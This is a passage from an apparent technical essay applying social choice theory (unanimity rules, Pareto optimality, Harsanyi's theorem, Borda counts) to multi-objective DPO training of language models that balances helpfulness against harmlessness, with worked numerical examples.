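*A foundation for Pareto optimality* (Duddy and Piggins, 2020) adds a formal argument for keeping every undominated option eligible. It requires that if a method rejects x, it must choose some y that would rule out x whenever the voters rank x and y as they do now. Combined with equal treatment, the strengthened Pareto principle and a condition on ties, this requirement means the method must choose all undominated options and no others. If one voter ranks x, y, z and another ranks z, y, x, the compromise y stays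 eligible although it is nobody's favourite. Likewise, a careful partial answer can be eligible without being the most helpful or the most harmless response.

Sen also distinguishes tentative incompleteness, which more information could remove, from assertive incompleteness, which remains after all the reasoning is done. Conflict pairs can involve either kind. Knowing who is asking may settle whether to give a detailed answer about medication, but it may not settle how much risk a useful answer is worth. The unanimity filter discards both kinds of pair, even though better scoring could resolve some of the tentative ones.

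But someone still has to choose. Sen recognises this, and Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls it "decisional inescapability". A deployed model has to respond to each prompt in some way, and a refusal is also a response. His advice to take any maximal option works for a single choice, but a model makes many. Suppose it faces two prompts, each with two possible responses:

| Prompt | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
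|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 | 3 |
| 1 | B | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | X | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | Y | 3 | 5 |

Both pairs conflict, so all four responses are maximal. If the model gives A and Y, the totals are 12 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness. If it gives B and X, they are 13 and 10, which is better on both. A and Y are each defensible, but a model that chooses both gives up 3 points of harmlessness to gain 4 of helpfulness on the first prompt, then declines to give up 1 point to gain 5 on the second. A developer who cares about average scores therefore can't leave these choices to chance. The model needs to trade harmlessness for helpfulness at a reasonably steady rate across prompts, which amounts to weighting the two objectives.

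A series of allowed replacements can also lead to a worse response. Suppose a developer replaces B with A, which is allowed because the two are unranked, and later A with D for the same reason. D is worse than B on both objectives. The developer could prevent this by keeping the current response until another one dominates it, but then the final response would depend on the starting one.

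## How disagreement protects the starting model

Suppose a developer keeps a model's current response until another one beats it on every objective. The outcome then depends on the starting response, even when the scores are the same. In the running example, a model that starts with A, the helpful but risky response, keeps A, and one that starts with B, the safer response, keeps B. A model that starts with D switches to B, which beats D on both objectives.

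Under a unanimity rule, any voter can veto a change, so the status quo stays whenever voters disagree. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, distinguish two complaints about this. The first is that such rules treat the options unequally. In their example, three of five voters want a change, and it fails because it needs a two-thirds majority. If all five switch sides, only two want the change and it fails again, although a rule that treated both options equally would reverse its result. The second complaint is that voters who like the status quo get their way without persuading anyone. In training, the reference model determines which objective has this advantage. If the model tends to give risky but useful answers, the advantage goes to helpfulness.

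### The case for requiring everyone's consent

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued that a parliament should approve public spending, along with the taxes to pay for it, only by a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote. Nobody would then pay more for a public service than it was worth to them. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, points out that Wicksell's system required unanimity to continue spending as well as to increase it, so the existing budget was not the default. Even under a unanimity rule, then, someone has to choose what happens when people disagree.

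Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, compare two costs that a person can expect from a voting rule. External costs are the losses a person suffers when outvoted. They shrink as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero only when everyone must agree. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which grow as more people have to agree. If reaching agreement took no time or effort, a rational person would always choose unanimity.

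A unanimity rule would block most changes if each one had to benefit everyone directly, but Buchanan and Tullock allow compensation. In their example, a factory's smoke dirties the surrounding houses, and its owners would veto a rule that made them install cleaner equipment at their own expense. But if the smoke does more damage than the equipment costs, the householders can pay for the equipment through a tax and still benefit, so everyone can agree. If no payment could win everyone's consent, even with free negotiation, they conclude that the externality was only apparent.

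The next chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains why people might still settle for less than unanimity. Each person can hold out for a larger share of the gains when a project needs everyone's consent, but the organisers can turn to somebody else if they need only 80%. Some towns' zoning rules work this way, allowing an exception unless 20% of nearby property owners object. People who don't know which side they will be on in future disputes may agree unanimously to decide them by a smaller majority.

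Much of this argument doesn't apply to objectives, because a harmlessness score can't hold out for a better offer and doesn't suffer when a developer overrules it. The unanimity filter's decision costs are the discarded pairs and the computing time needed to replace them, and both also rise steeply with the number of objectives. The counterpart of compensation is a new response that is better on every objective.

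### Objections to the veto

Rae argues that universal consent is impossible when people disagree about a decision they can't avoid. If one neighbour wants the smoke stopped and another wants the factory left alone, one of them will have to live with a result he opposes, even if the authorities do nothing, and the unanimity rule only determines which one. In Rae's example, the rule lets someone keep a "twenty-seventh fur coat" instead of feeding another person's sick child. Large groups will also rarely agree. By a formula Rae gives, if each of 1,000 people has an independent 1% chance of losing from a proposal, the chance that nobody loses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

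The philosopher Brian Barry objected in *Political Argument* (1965) that people can use a veto to extort concessions. Someone who doesn't mind a project may still block it until the others pay him, and worthwhile projects can fail as a result. Rae quotes an older version of this worry from Alexander Hamilton, who argued that if a country needed more than a majority to make peace, an ally who wanted to prolong the war could bribe a few people to block a treaty.

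Amartya Sen objects in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that unanimity can preserve extreme inequality. In an economy where nobody can gain without someone else losing, some people may be starving while others live in luxury. Any transfer of food would make the rich slightly worse off, so they could block it.

Munger and Vanberg reply on Buchanan's behalf that anyone who wants to override the status quo needs a standard for judging which changes are legitimate. Buchanan doubted that any such standard existed apart from agreement, and he thought social scientists had no right to impose their own values on everyone else.

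This is a serious reply when the veto belongs to citizens, but it gives little support to a veto for objectives. The objectives are the developer's own, and weighing them is part of the developer's job. Nobody agreed to the reference model's balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, which comes from whatever the model learned earlier. A developer may have good reason to protect that balance, such as months of safety testing, but disagreement between objectives is not itself such a reason.

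### Inertia

A single person with incomplete preferences can behave like a committee whose members each have a veto. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) describes someone who can't settle on one set of probabilities and so considers many. He prefers one gamble to another only if it has a higher expected value under all of them. Suppose a ticket pays him 1 if it rains and costs him 1 if it doesn't, and he puts the chance of rain anywhere between 40% and 60%. The ticket's expected value is then between −0.2 and 0.2, so he prefers neither having it nor going without it.

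Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the person accepts a new option only if he prefers it to what he already has. He therefore declines the ticket if someone offers it but keeps it if he already has it, so his preferences alone don't predict whether he will end up with one.

An advantage of inertia is that it would stop a developer from replacing B with A and then A with D, which is worse than B. If every accepted change is an improvement, no series of changes can leave someone worse off than at the start. But Bewley says explicitly that switching to an incomparable option would be equally rational. Inertia is therefore an assumption beyond what rationality requires, and a developer can build it into training without noticing.

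### A preference of 4 to 1 before and after training

Take a pool of only A, B and C. Its unanimous pairs are A over C and B over C, and the dataset contains each of them once. Suppose the reference model gives A 64% of the time, B 16% and C 20%, so it favours A over B by 4 to 1. Let each response have its own free parameter, and write u_A, u_B and u_C for the changes in these parameters during training. The trained model's probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(u_y), and the DPO loss is

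L = −log σ(β(u_A − u_C)) − log σ(β(u_B − u_C)).

All three changes start at zero. Swapping A and B leaves the loss the same, so gradient descent raises u_A and u_B by equal amounts at every step. On the first step, each rises by ηβ/2, where η is the learning rate, and u_C falls by ηβ. Since u_A = u_B throughout training,

π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · exp(u_A − u_B) = 4.

If training continues until u_A − u_C = 2, the model gives A about 77% of the time, B 19% and C 3%. It has learned to avoid C but still favours A over B by 4 to 1. If the reference model had favoured B by 4 to 1, the same training would have preserved those odds. Training with a separate reward model gives the same result if the rewards of A and B start out equal, because equal rewards leave the reference model's odds between them unchanged.

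In a real model, responses share parameters, which can break this symmetry. If learning to avoid C makes the model give more warnings, and B contains more warnings than A, then B gains more. Adding D to the pool would also break the symmetry by giving B an extra win.

The two comparisons must also carry equal weight. They won't if the developer samples responses from the reference model and trains on every unanimous pair, because the model produces an A and a C together four times as often as a B and a C. A's first step is then four times as large as B's, and the trained model favours A by more than 4 to 1.

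Including the conflict pair with both labels wouldn't remove the reference model's advantage. If half of the labels favour A and half favour B, the DPO loss on that pair is lowest when u_A = u_B, which again means odds of 4 to 1. The odds shift only if the labels favour one side. With β = 0.1, the value Xu and colleagues used, 53.5% of the labels favouring B is enough to put the lowest loss on this pair at even odds. The veto can therefore protect a strong preference that weak evidence would have overturned.

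### A test on existing comparisons

Xu and colleagues ran an experiment in which a real model may have had this kind of protection. They took an existing dataset of helpfulness comparisons and separated the pairs whose winner was also more harmless from the rest. They then trained their harmless LLaMA-3 model on each part and on the whole dataset. (The paper's main text names the dataset as UltraFeedback and an appendix names it as HelpSteer2, but the scores match the paper's other UltraFeedback results.)

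| Data for the helpfulness stage | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 90.96 | 43.35 |
| All pairs | 56.53 | 72.29 |
| Conflict pairs only | 43.12 | 74.12 |

Training on the unanimous pairs left harmlessness almost unchanged and produced only a fifth of the helpfulness gain that came from using all pairs. A veto would have this effect, and the way Xu and colleagues scored harmlessness makes that explanation more plausible. They used the reward implied by the starting model, which measures how much harmlessness training had raised a response's probability. A pair therefore passed only if that training had already raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's, so the filter selected comparisons that reinforced what the model had just learned.

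Xu and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness gain may have been small because there was less data, but they don't report the size of either part. In HelpSteer2, 40% of pairs pass the unanimity test. With a similar share here, the conflict set would be only 1.5 times as large as the unanimous set. The conflict set also produced slightly more helpfulness than the full dataset, despite being smaller. Both points count against the data explanation, but a very small unanimous set could still explain the small gain.

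Training only on unanimous pairs can still produce a large gain in helpfulness. Reward Consistency Sampling, which finds a unanimous pair for most prompts, brought the helpful win rate to 71.13. But those pairs included new responses, and Xu and colleagues chose the pairs with the largest helpfulness gaps, so the amount of data wasn't the only difference.

A size-matched test would help show whether the shortage of data or the veto explains the result. The developer would draw as many pairs at random from the full dataset as there are unanimous pairs, then train the same starting model on them for the same number of steps. A helpful win rate near 43 would mean that the shortage of data explains the result, while a rate of 60 or 70 would suggest that the veto does. A third run on the same number of conflict pairs would show how much helpfulness the model learns from those. Measuring the noise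 would require several random draws. Matching the size of the helpfulness gaps would also help, since the model may learn less from unanimous pairs simply because their winners are only slightly more helpful.

### Training steps that no objective opposes

Multiple-gradient descent applies a veto to each training step rather than to each pair, as the filter does. It keeps a separate loss for each objective and looks for a step that lowers all of them. Let gᵢ be the gradient of objective i's loss, and let g be the shortest vector among all weighted averages of these gradients. If g isn't zero, then g · gᵢ ≥ |g|² for every i, since otherwise mixing in a little more of gᵢ would give a shorter average. A small enough step along −g therefore lowers every loss. If g is zero, no direction lowers every loss, and the method stops at what is called a Pareto-critical point.

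Two simple losses show why the starting point matters:

L₁ = (x − 1)² + y² and L₂ = (x + 1)² + y².

Every point with y = 0 and x between −1 and 1 is Pareto-critical, because moving along that line lowers one loss and raises the other. At (0.6, 2), the gradients are (−0.8, 4) and (3.2, 4), and their shortest weighted average is (0, 4). Multiple-gradient descent therefore moves straight down and stops at (0.6, 0). From (−0.6, 2), it stops at (−0.6, 0). It stops at the first Pareto-critical point it reaches because any further move would raise at least one loss. Ordinary gradient descent on w₁L₁ + w₂L₂, with weights that add up to 1, ends at (w₁ − w₂, 0) from any starting point.

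*The Costs of Decision-Making* describes a similar process with two people who trade coconuts for apples. Each trade that benefits both narrows the range of further trades that would benefit both. They stop when one can gain only at the other's expense, and the goods they started with limit which final divisions they can reach.

With DPO losses and two objectives, the first step of multiple-gradient descent has a simple form. Let U be the gradient from the unanimous pairs, and K the gradient that the conflict pairs contribute to the helpfulness loss. Harmlessness has the opposite labels on those pairs. At the start of training, when the model still equals the reference model, the conflict pairs therefore contribute exactly −K to its loss. The two gradients are U + K and U − K, and every weighted average of them has the form

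U + sK, with s between −1 and 1.

If the dataset has only conflict pairs, U is zero, so the shortest average is also zero and the model never changes. Otherwise, the shortest average removes U's component along K, provided that |U · K| is at most |K|². The method then learns from the unanimous pairs while cancelling their overall side effect on the conflict pairs. This protects the reference model more strictly than the filter does, because filtering leaves that side effect in place.

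*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises multiple-gradient descent because it may end at an arbitrary Pareto-critical point instead of the trade-off the user wants. The paper's method, RACO, starts from the gradient of the weighted loss, g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂. It adds a correction that favours whichever objective would otherwise do worst, and limits how much low-weight objectives can influence that correction. The correction has length c|g₀|, with c below 1, so it can change the step's direction but cannot cancel the step.

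RACO therefore doesn't let a single objective block an update. In the example with two losses and equal weights, g₀ at (0.6, 0) is (1.2, 0), and the correction has length 1.2c in the opposite direction. With c = 0.4, a value Chen and colleagues use for some models, this leaves (0.72, 0), so RACO keeps moving towards x = 0 even though L₁ rises. Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is both Pareto-critical and a critical point of the weighted loss.

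RACO was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, where quality and brevity favoured different summaries in 60% of pairs. With unequal weights, RACO improved both measures for a Qwen model, while two other weighted methods generally improved the more heavily weighted measure and worsened the other. Plain gradient descent on the weighted loss has the same stopping points in theory, so RACO's advantage probably comes from the path it takes during a limited training run.

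### Training order and compensation

When a developer trains for one objective at a time, the order of the stages determines the status quo. Without a filter, the later stage has the advantage. When Xu and colleagues used the original data to train for harmlessness and then helpfulness, the model had a harmless rate of 56.5% and a helpful win rate of 72.3%. The reverse order gave a harmless rate of 75.1% and a helpful win rate of 62.4%.

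A strict veto would favor what the model learned in the earlier stage. It would keep a harmless model harmless, but it would also preserve the behavior of the model that Xu and colleagues trained only for helpfulness, which had a harmless rate of 38.5% and a helpful win rate of 77.2%. This prediction is untested because they didn't train that model on the existing unanimous pairs.

With newly sampled unanimous pairs, Xu and colleagues tried both orders, and the order made little difference. Putting harmlessness first gave 84.4% and 71.1%, and putting helpfulness first gave 85.4% and 72.4%. New responses can serve the same purpose as compensation. If B is less helpful than A, the unanimity rule blocks a move from A to B, but it allows a move from A to a new response that beats both A and B on every objective. Their choice of pairs may also have contributed, since they picked those with the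 largest gap on the objective that came second, which each starting model lacked.

Munger and Vanberg explain that Buchanan insisted the winners must actually compensate the losers, not just gain more than the losers lose. Similarly, a better response helps only if the model can produce it. The starting point can still matter. A new response with scores of 10 and 4 beats A but not B, while one with scores of 6 and 8 beats B but not A. If these are the best new responses available, a model that starts with A stays risky and one that starts with B stays cautious.

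A gain on one prompt can also make up for a loss on another. In the earlier example with two prompts, moving from A to B and from Y to X improves both totals, although the unanimity rule would reject either change alone. Finding such a trade requires scores, because the labels in a DPO dataset record which response won on each objective but not by how much.

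## How training ranks the pairs it never saw

In a pool of only A, B and C, training on the unanimous pairs keeps the ratio of A's probability to B's the same as in the reference model, because each has one win over C. Few pools are this symmetrical. If we add a response D that B beats on every objective but A does not, B has two wins and A still has one, so training changes the ratio even though no label compares A with B. Their order can therefore depend on poor responses that nobody would choose, or on the units in which a scorer grades.

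### Many rankings fit the same pairs

A complete ranking extends a partial one if it preserves the order of every pair that the partial one ranks. The responses in the running example are A (9 for helpfulness, 3 for harmlessness), B (5, 6), C (4, 2) and D (3, 5). Their unanimous pairs are A over C, B over C and B over D. This partial ranking has the five extensions listed earlier, including BACD. A finite set of responses always has at least one extension. Ranking any undominated response first, removing it from the set, and repeating with the rest produces one.

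If neither x nor y dominates the other, some extensions of the partial ranking put x higher and others put y higher. Adding "x over y" to the partial ranking could cause a contradiction only if a chain of dominance already led from y down to x, but then y would dominate x. The same argument applies to "y over x". Adding responses to the pool doesn't change this. If a prompt has ten responses and none dominates another, all 3.6 million orders are possible.

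A weighted sum of the scores can't produce every extension. For example, the ranking BACD puts B above A, which requires helpfulness to have less than about 43% of the weight, and C above D, which requires more than 75%. A reward model that can set each response's value independently could still learn BACD.

### Harsanyi's theorem

There is a strong argument for using only weighted sums, and it comes from ranking lotteries as well as single outcomes. The theorem behind it goes back to Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three conditions:

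1. The overall ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Each individual's ranking obeys them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists the axioms as completeness, transitivity, independence (mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion doesn't change their order) and continuity. Continuity rules out an outcome so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

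Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people also works for two objectives. Let R(h, s) be the reward of a response with helpfulness h and harmlessness s, both out of ten, and suppose that each objective ranks lotteries by average score. Compare two coin flips:

- The first gives A, with scores (9, 3), or a response with scores (0, 0).
- The second gives a response with scores (9, 0) or one with scores (0, 3).

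Both have an average helpfulness of 4.5 and an average harmlessness of 1.5, so by the third condition they are equally good overall. If R(0, 0) = 0, this means

R(9, 3) = R(9, 0) + R(0, 3).

A response with scores (9, 0) also has the same averages as a 90% chance of (10, 0) and a 10% chance of (0, 0), so R(9, 0) = 0.9 · R(10, 0). The same reasoning for harmlessness gives

R(9, 3) = 0.9 · R(10, 0) + 0.3 · R(0, 10).

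For B, the formula is 0.5 · R(10, 0) + 0.6 · R(0, 10). A ranks above B if R(10, 0) is more than three quarters of R(0, 10), and below B if it is less. The theorem requires only that both numbers be positive.

These conditions fit preference training well. A language model that samples its responses is a lottery, and apart from the KL penalty, training maximises its average reward, so the first condition holds. Developers usually judge each objective by an average, such as a mean score or a harmless rate. The third condition then means that a model with better averages on both objectives must have a higher average reward. If the averages run over many prompts, the weights must also be the same for every prompt, which is the steady rate of exchange needed in the earlier example with two prompts.

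The unanimity rule fails the first condition because it doesn't rank pairs on which the objectives disagree. A reward ranks every pair, so it has to contain some rate of exchange between the objectives, whether or not anybody chose it.

The form of the third condition affects which signs the weights can have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that in 1955 Harsanyi used a version that covers only indifference, and suggested the stronger one in a footnote. With indifference alone, the weights can be negative. Kurata and Nakamura explain, for a related theorem, that such a condition lets the collective rank a lottery lower because everyone likes it more. With the weak Pareto principle, if there is at least one pair on which everyone strictly agrees, no weight can be negative, but some can be zero.

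### What a utility measures

Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about what Harsanyi proved. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) write that his theorems were first acclaimed as pathbreaking but later criticised by Amartya Sen as hardly relevant to social ethics. Sen's objection, which John Weymark developed, is that the utilities in the theorem describe how a person ranks lotteries and may not measure how well off they are. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no single exact scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to supply one.

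The same doubt applies to a score out of ten. A scorer may put responses in the right order even if a step from 3 to 5 is not worth the same as a step from 7 to 9. Ranking lotteries by average score still meets the second condition, but a higher average may not be a real improvement, which weakens the case for applying the third condition to average scores. A developer who reports average scores already assumes that equal steps are worth the same.

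Greaves accepts a second criticism, that Harsanyi established only a weighted sum of well-being. Each person's utility has an arbitrary zero and unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that one can always choose units that make all the weights equal 1, but this only moves the question from the weights to the units.

Shirali and colleagues derived weighted sums without lotteries. Adding 10 to all of one voter's rewards doesn't change that voter's Bradley-Terry votes, so the addition can't be detected from the data. They proved that, under mild regularity conditions, if such additions must not change the collective ranking, the collective reward has to be a weighted sum plus a constant. Ranking A and B by their lower score fails this requirement. Suppose A scores 3 for harmlessness and 9 on the other objective, while B scores 6 and 5. B wins because its lower score is 5 and A's is 3. After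 adding 10 to every harmlessness score, the lower scores are 9 for A and 5 for B, so A wins. Multiplying the two scores also fails. B wins by 30 to 27 before the addition, and A wins by 117 to 80 after it.

### Wins minus losses

Harsanyi's theorem describes what a consistent reward would look like, but training on unanimous pairs doesn't have to produce one. Suppose each response has its own free parameter, as in the earlier example with only A, B and C. On the first DPO step, each unanimous pair raises the winner's parameter and lowers the loser's by the same amount. In units of that amount, each parameter moves by the response's wins minus its losses:

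| Response | Wins | Losses | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Training ranks the responses B, A, D, C, from best to worst. B ranks above A because B also beats D, a cautious response, on both objectives.

If D is replaced with E, a worse version of A that scores 8 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, the unanimous pairs become A over C, B over C and A over E. A moves by +2 and B by +1, so A is ahead. If the pool contains both D and E, A and B tie with two wins each. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores of A and B are the same in all three pools.

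A response therefore gains from having inferior versions of itself in the pool. When a developer samples the pool from the reference model, that model influences the ranking in another way. A model that mostly writes risky answers will produce many responses like E, and each one adds a win for A. Hollender and Kraiczy cite work by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, who showed that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can make training robust to near-copies of a response. Reweighting would stop ten near-copies of E from counting ten times, but E would still add a win for A.

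With small steps on the original pool, B's lead over A grows throughout training. By symmetry, A's parameter is always the negative of D's, and B's the negative of C's. The pairs A over C and B over D therefore raise A and B equally. The remaining pair, B over C, always adds to B's lead, but by less and less as the gap between B and C widens.

This can overturn a strong preference in the reference model. Suppose that model favours A over B by 4 to 1, and β is 0.1. The odds fall to 1 to 1 early in training, when the implied rewards give A only a 61% chance of beating C. Without D in the pool, the odds would have stayed at 4 to 1.

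Label smoothing, a common adjustment to the labels, removes B's lead if training runs to the end. The loss treats each label as correct with a probability of, say, 90%. The best gap for each pair is then log 9, or about 2.2, and all three pairs can have exactly that gap. A and B are both 2.2 above C, so they tie, and the odds of A against B return to where they started. If training stops earlier, B is ahead.

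The free parameters also violate Harsanyi's third condition. Take the rewards after the first step and compare two lotteries:

| Lottery | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% B, 50% C | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 30% A, 70% D | 4.8 | 4.4 | −0.4 |

The second lottery is better on both objectives but has a lower average reward. The reward therefore ranks the two lotteries in the wrong order, even though it ranks every unanimous pair of single responses correctly. This matters because the KL penalty keeps a trained model sampling from several responses instead of always giving the best one.

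### A reward that uses the scores

A language model doesn't learn a separate value for each response. It generalises from features that responses share. The simplest version is a reward that is linear in the two scores, so that training sets one weight for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. If both weights start at zero, the first step moves them in the direction of the summed differences between winners and losers:

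(5, 1) + (1, 4) + (2, 1) = (8, 6).

With these weights, A scores 9 · 8 + 3 · 6 = 90 and B scores 5 · 8 + 6 · 6 = 76, so A is ahead. D scores 54 and C scores 44. Training on the same pairs put B ahead when each response had a free parameter.

Suppose the harmlessness scorer grades out of twenty, so all its scores double. The labels stay the same, but the summed differences become (8, 12). A gets 9 · 8 + 6 · 12 = 144 and B gets 5 · 8 + 12 · 12 = 184, so B is ahead. Doubling the scale doubles both the harmlessness scores and the weight that training gives them, so a given improvement in harmlessness counts four times as much relative to helpfulness as before. A and B tie if the harmlessness scores grow by a third, and any larger increase puts B ahead. Rescaling does not affect free parameters, because they depend only on the labels.

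The difference comes from how each training pair affects A's lead over B. For a linear reward, the effect is the inner product of (A minus B) and (winner minus loser). With free parameters, it is +1 when A wins and −1 when B wins.

| Training pair | Free parameters | Linear | Linear, harmlessness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | +1 | +17 | +8 |
| B over C | −1 | −8 | −44 |
| B over D | −1 | +5 | −4 |
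| Total | −1 | +14 | −40 |

With a linear reward and the original scores, training on B's win over D favors A. B beats D by 2 points on helpfulness and only 1 on harmlessness, so the pair raises the reward's weight on helpfulness more than its weight on harmlessness, and A is the more helpful response.

Changing the pool can also have opposite effects in the two kinds of model. Replacing D with E gave A the lead when each response had a free parameter. With a linear reward, the same replacement narrows A's lead to 84 to 77. A beats E by 1 point on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, so that pair adds more weight to harmlessness. The summed differences become (7, 7), and helpfulness falls from 57% of the weight to 50%.

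The linear results still differ after longer training. As the larger gaps grow, their pairs contribute less to the loss, and the weights turn towards the direction that makes the smallest gap as large as possible for weights of a given length. This direction is (2, 1) with the original scores, which puts A ahead by 21 to 16, and (1, 1) with doubled harmlessness scores, which puts B ahead by 17 to 15.

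Linearity settles the ranking of some pairs outside the training set. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that a linear voter who prefers two directions also prefers any combination of them with non-negative weights. A linear reward that ranks the three training pairs correctly must therefore prefer every such combination of (5, 1) and (1, 4). Going from B to A is a change of (4, −3), and neither this change nor its reverse is such a combination, so linearity does not settle that pair. The same is true of the other two conflict pairs.

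The range is also too narrow to guarantee that the reward gives harmlessness a positive weight. A reward with weights of 1 for helpfulness and −0.2 for harmlessness ranks all three training pairs correctly, with gaps of 4.8, 0.2 and 1.8. The three comparisons therefore don't rule out this reward, although Harsanyi's third condition would. A developer can narrow the set of possible rewards by including unanimous pairs whose winner is much better on one objective and barely better on the other.

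A language model's features are neither separate parameters nor a pair of scores, so only tests on trained networks can show which calculation better matches how a language model behaves. The developer who builds the dataset also usually doesn't know what those features are.

### Borda count in standard training

Training on every comparison also lets the pool decide, though in a more orderly way. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, raising or lowering any single reward r(y) makes no difference to first order. If the rewards are free, this means that for each response y,

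average over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = average over y′ of the actual rate at which y beats y′.

The right-hand side is the response's Borda count. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count gets a higher reward. Shirali and colleagues adapt this result from earlier work and show that it also holds for the reward implied by a DPO model.

With two objectives, the unanimity filter doesn't change the first step. A conflict pair with both labels gives each response one win and one loss, which cancel. In the running example, the Borda count gives B 5 points, A 4, D 2 and C 1, and subtracting the average of 3 gives the wins minus losses in the earlier table. Dropping the conflict pairs matters only later in training, when they would have pulled the two responses' rewards together. On unanimous pairs alone, the equation has no finite solution, because matching an actual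 win rate of 100% would require an infinite gap between rewards, so the rewards depend on when and how training stops.

Shirali and colleagues give an example of how little it takes to change a Borda ranking. Two equally common types of user assign these rewards to three responses:

| Response | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y₂ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| y₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

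The average favours y₂. DPO does too when y₃ makes up 2% of the pool and the other two responses share the rest equally, but it favours y₁ when y₃ makes up 4%. More data wouldn't change this, because the example already assumes unlimited comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues also looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimating rewards separately for groups with different political leanings. In 306 questions, or 20%, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking, and in 136 of these it could alter the top answer. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the comparisons from some answers to others was enough to alter the ranking. They add that the Borda ranking matched the ranking by average reward in most questions, possibly because the groups often answered alike.

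### When unanimous votes reveal the sum

Under one assumption, unanimous labels contain exactly the information needed to rank a conflict pair. Shirali and colleagues assume that each type of user votes at random according to the Bradley-Terry model. If type i values y₁ above y₂ by Δᵢ, it votes for y₁ with probability σ(Δᵢ) and for y₂ with probability σ(−Δᵢ). The ratio of these two probabilities is exp(Δᵢ). When one user of each type votes independently, the odds that all of them choose y₁ rather than all of them choosing y₂ are the product of these ratios:

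exp(Δ₁) · exp(Δ₂) · … = exp(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …).

Among unanimous votes, y₁ therefore wins with probability σ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …), so the unanimous votes reveal the sum of the reward differences.

If two types have differences of +2 and −1, both vote for y₁ with probability 0.881 · 0.269 = 0.237, and both vote for y₂ with probability 0.119 · 0.731 = 0.087. They agree 32% of the time, and y₁ wins 0.237/0.324 = 73% of the unanimous votes, which matches the formula's σ(1). y₁ wins only 57% of all votes. Ordinary DPO would learn a reward difference of 0.30 from that share, although the average difference is 0.5.

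Shirali and colleagues multiply the reward gap in the DPO loss by the number of types so that DPO learns the average instead of the sum. Without this factor, DPO would learn the same order but with larger gaps, as if β were smaller.

Their example about summary length shows that ordinary DPO and training on unanimous votes can rank summaries differently. One type of voter gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. A second type gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. A third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Short and long summaries each have a higher average reward than medium ones, 1.33 against 1. But medium summaries win just over 50% of all votes against either, so ordinary DPO ranks them first. Among unanimous votes, a short summary beats a medium one 73% of the time, because the three types' reward differences (−1, +3 and −1) add up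 to +1 in favor of the short summary.

### Why a loss must discard split votes

The theorem mentioned at the start also assumes Bradley-Terry voters. It covers any loss that reliably finds the model with the best average reward, given enough data, and that depends on the two responses only through the probabilities the new model and the reference model give them. With more than three types, any such loss must ignore every split vote.

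The proof works out in two steps how a split vote could affect such a loss. The first step assumes that all types but one are nearly certain how they will vote. Only two voting patterns can then occur, and their effects on training must cancel when the model has the right average reward. The second step assumes that two types are undecided and at least one nearly certain type remains on each side, which requires at least four types. Four patterns can then occur, and effects that meet the first step's condition can't cancel across all four unless each is zero.

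To test the loss, Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on pairs of chatbot responses judged by three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The baseline used one vote per pair from a random type. For the new loss, they redrew the three votes on each pair until all of them agreed. The table shows how often the trained models ranked test pairs in the same order as the true average reward.

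| Training | Ordinary votes | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The gain is 4.3 points in both cases. However, redrawing kept every pair in the dataset, so the results don't show the main drawback of filtering. Labeling a pair also took at least three votes, and often many more, compared with one in the baseline. Some of the gain may come from this extra information.

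As a more efficient alternative, Shirali and colleagues suggest training one reward model for each type on all of that type's votes, averaging the models' rewards, and using the average to relabel the pairs. A developer with a separate scorer for each objective already has most of what this needs. The theorem covers only methods that train a language model directly on votes, so it is a weak argument for discarding conflict pairs.

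### Noise levels as weights

The result depends entirely on scorers sometimes voting for the response they scored lower. Suppose the score gap between A and B is +4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness. The Bradley-Terry formula converts each gap, divided by a noise level T, into a vote probability. A smaller T makes the votes more consistent.

| Noise level T | Votes that agree | Share of those for A |
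|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 62% |
| 1 | 6.4% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.28% | 88% |
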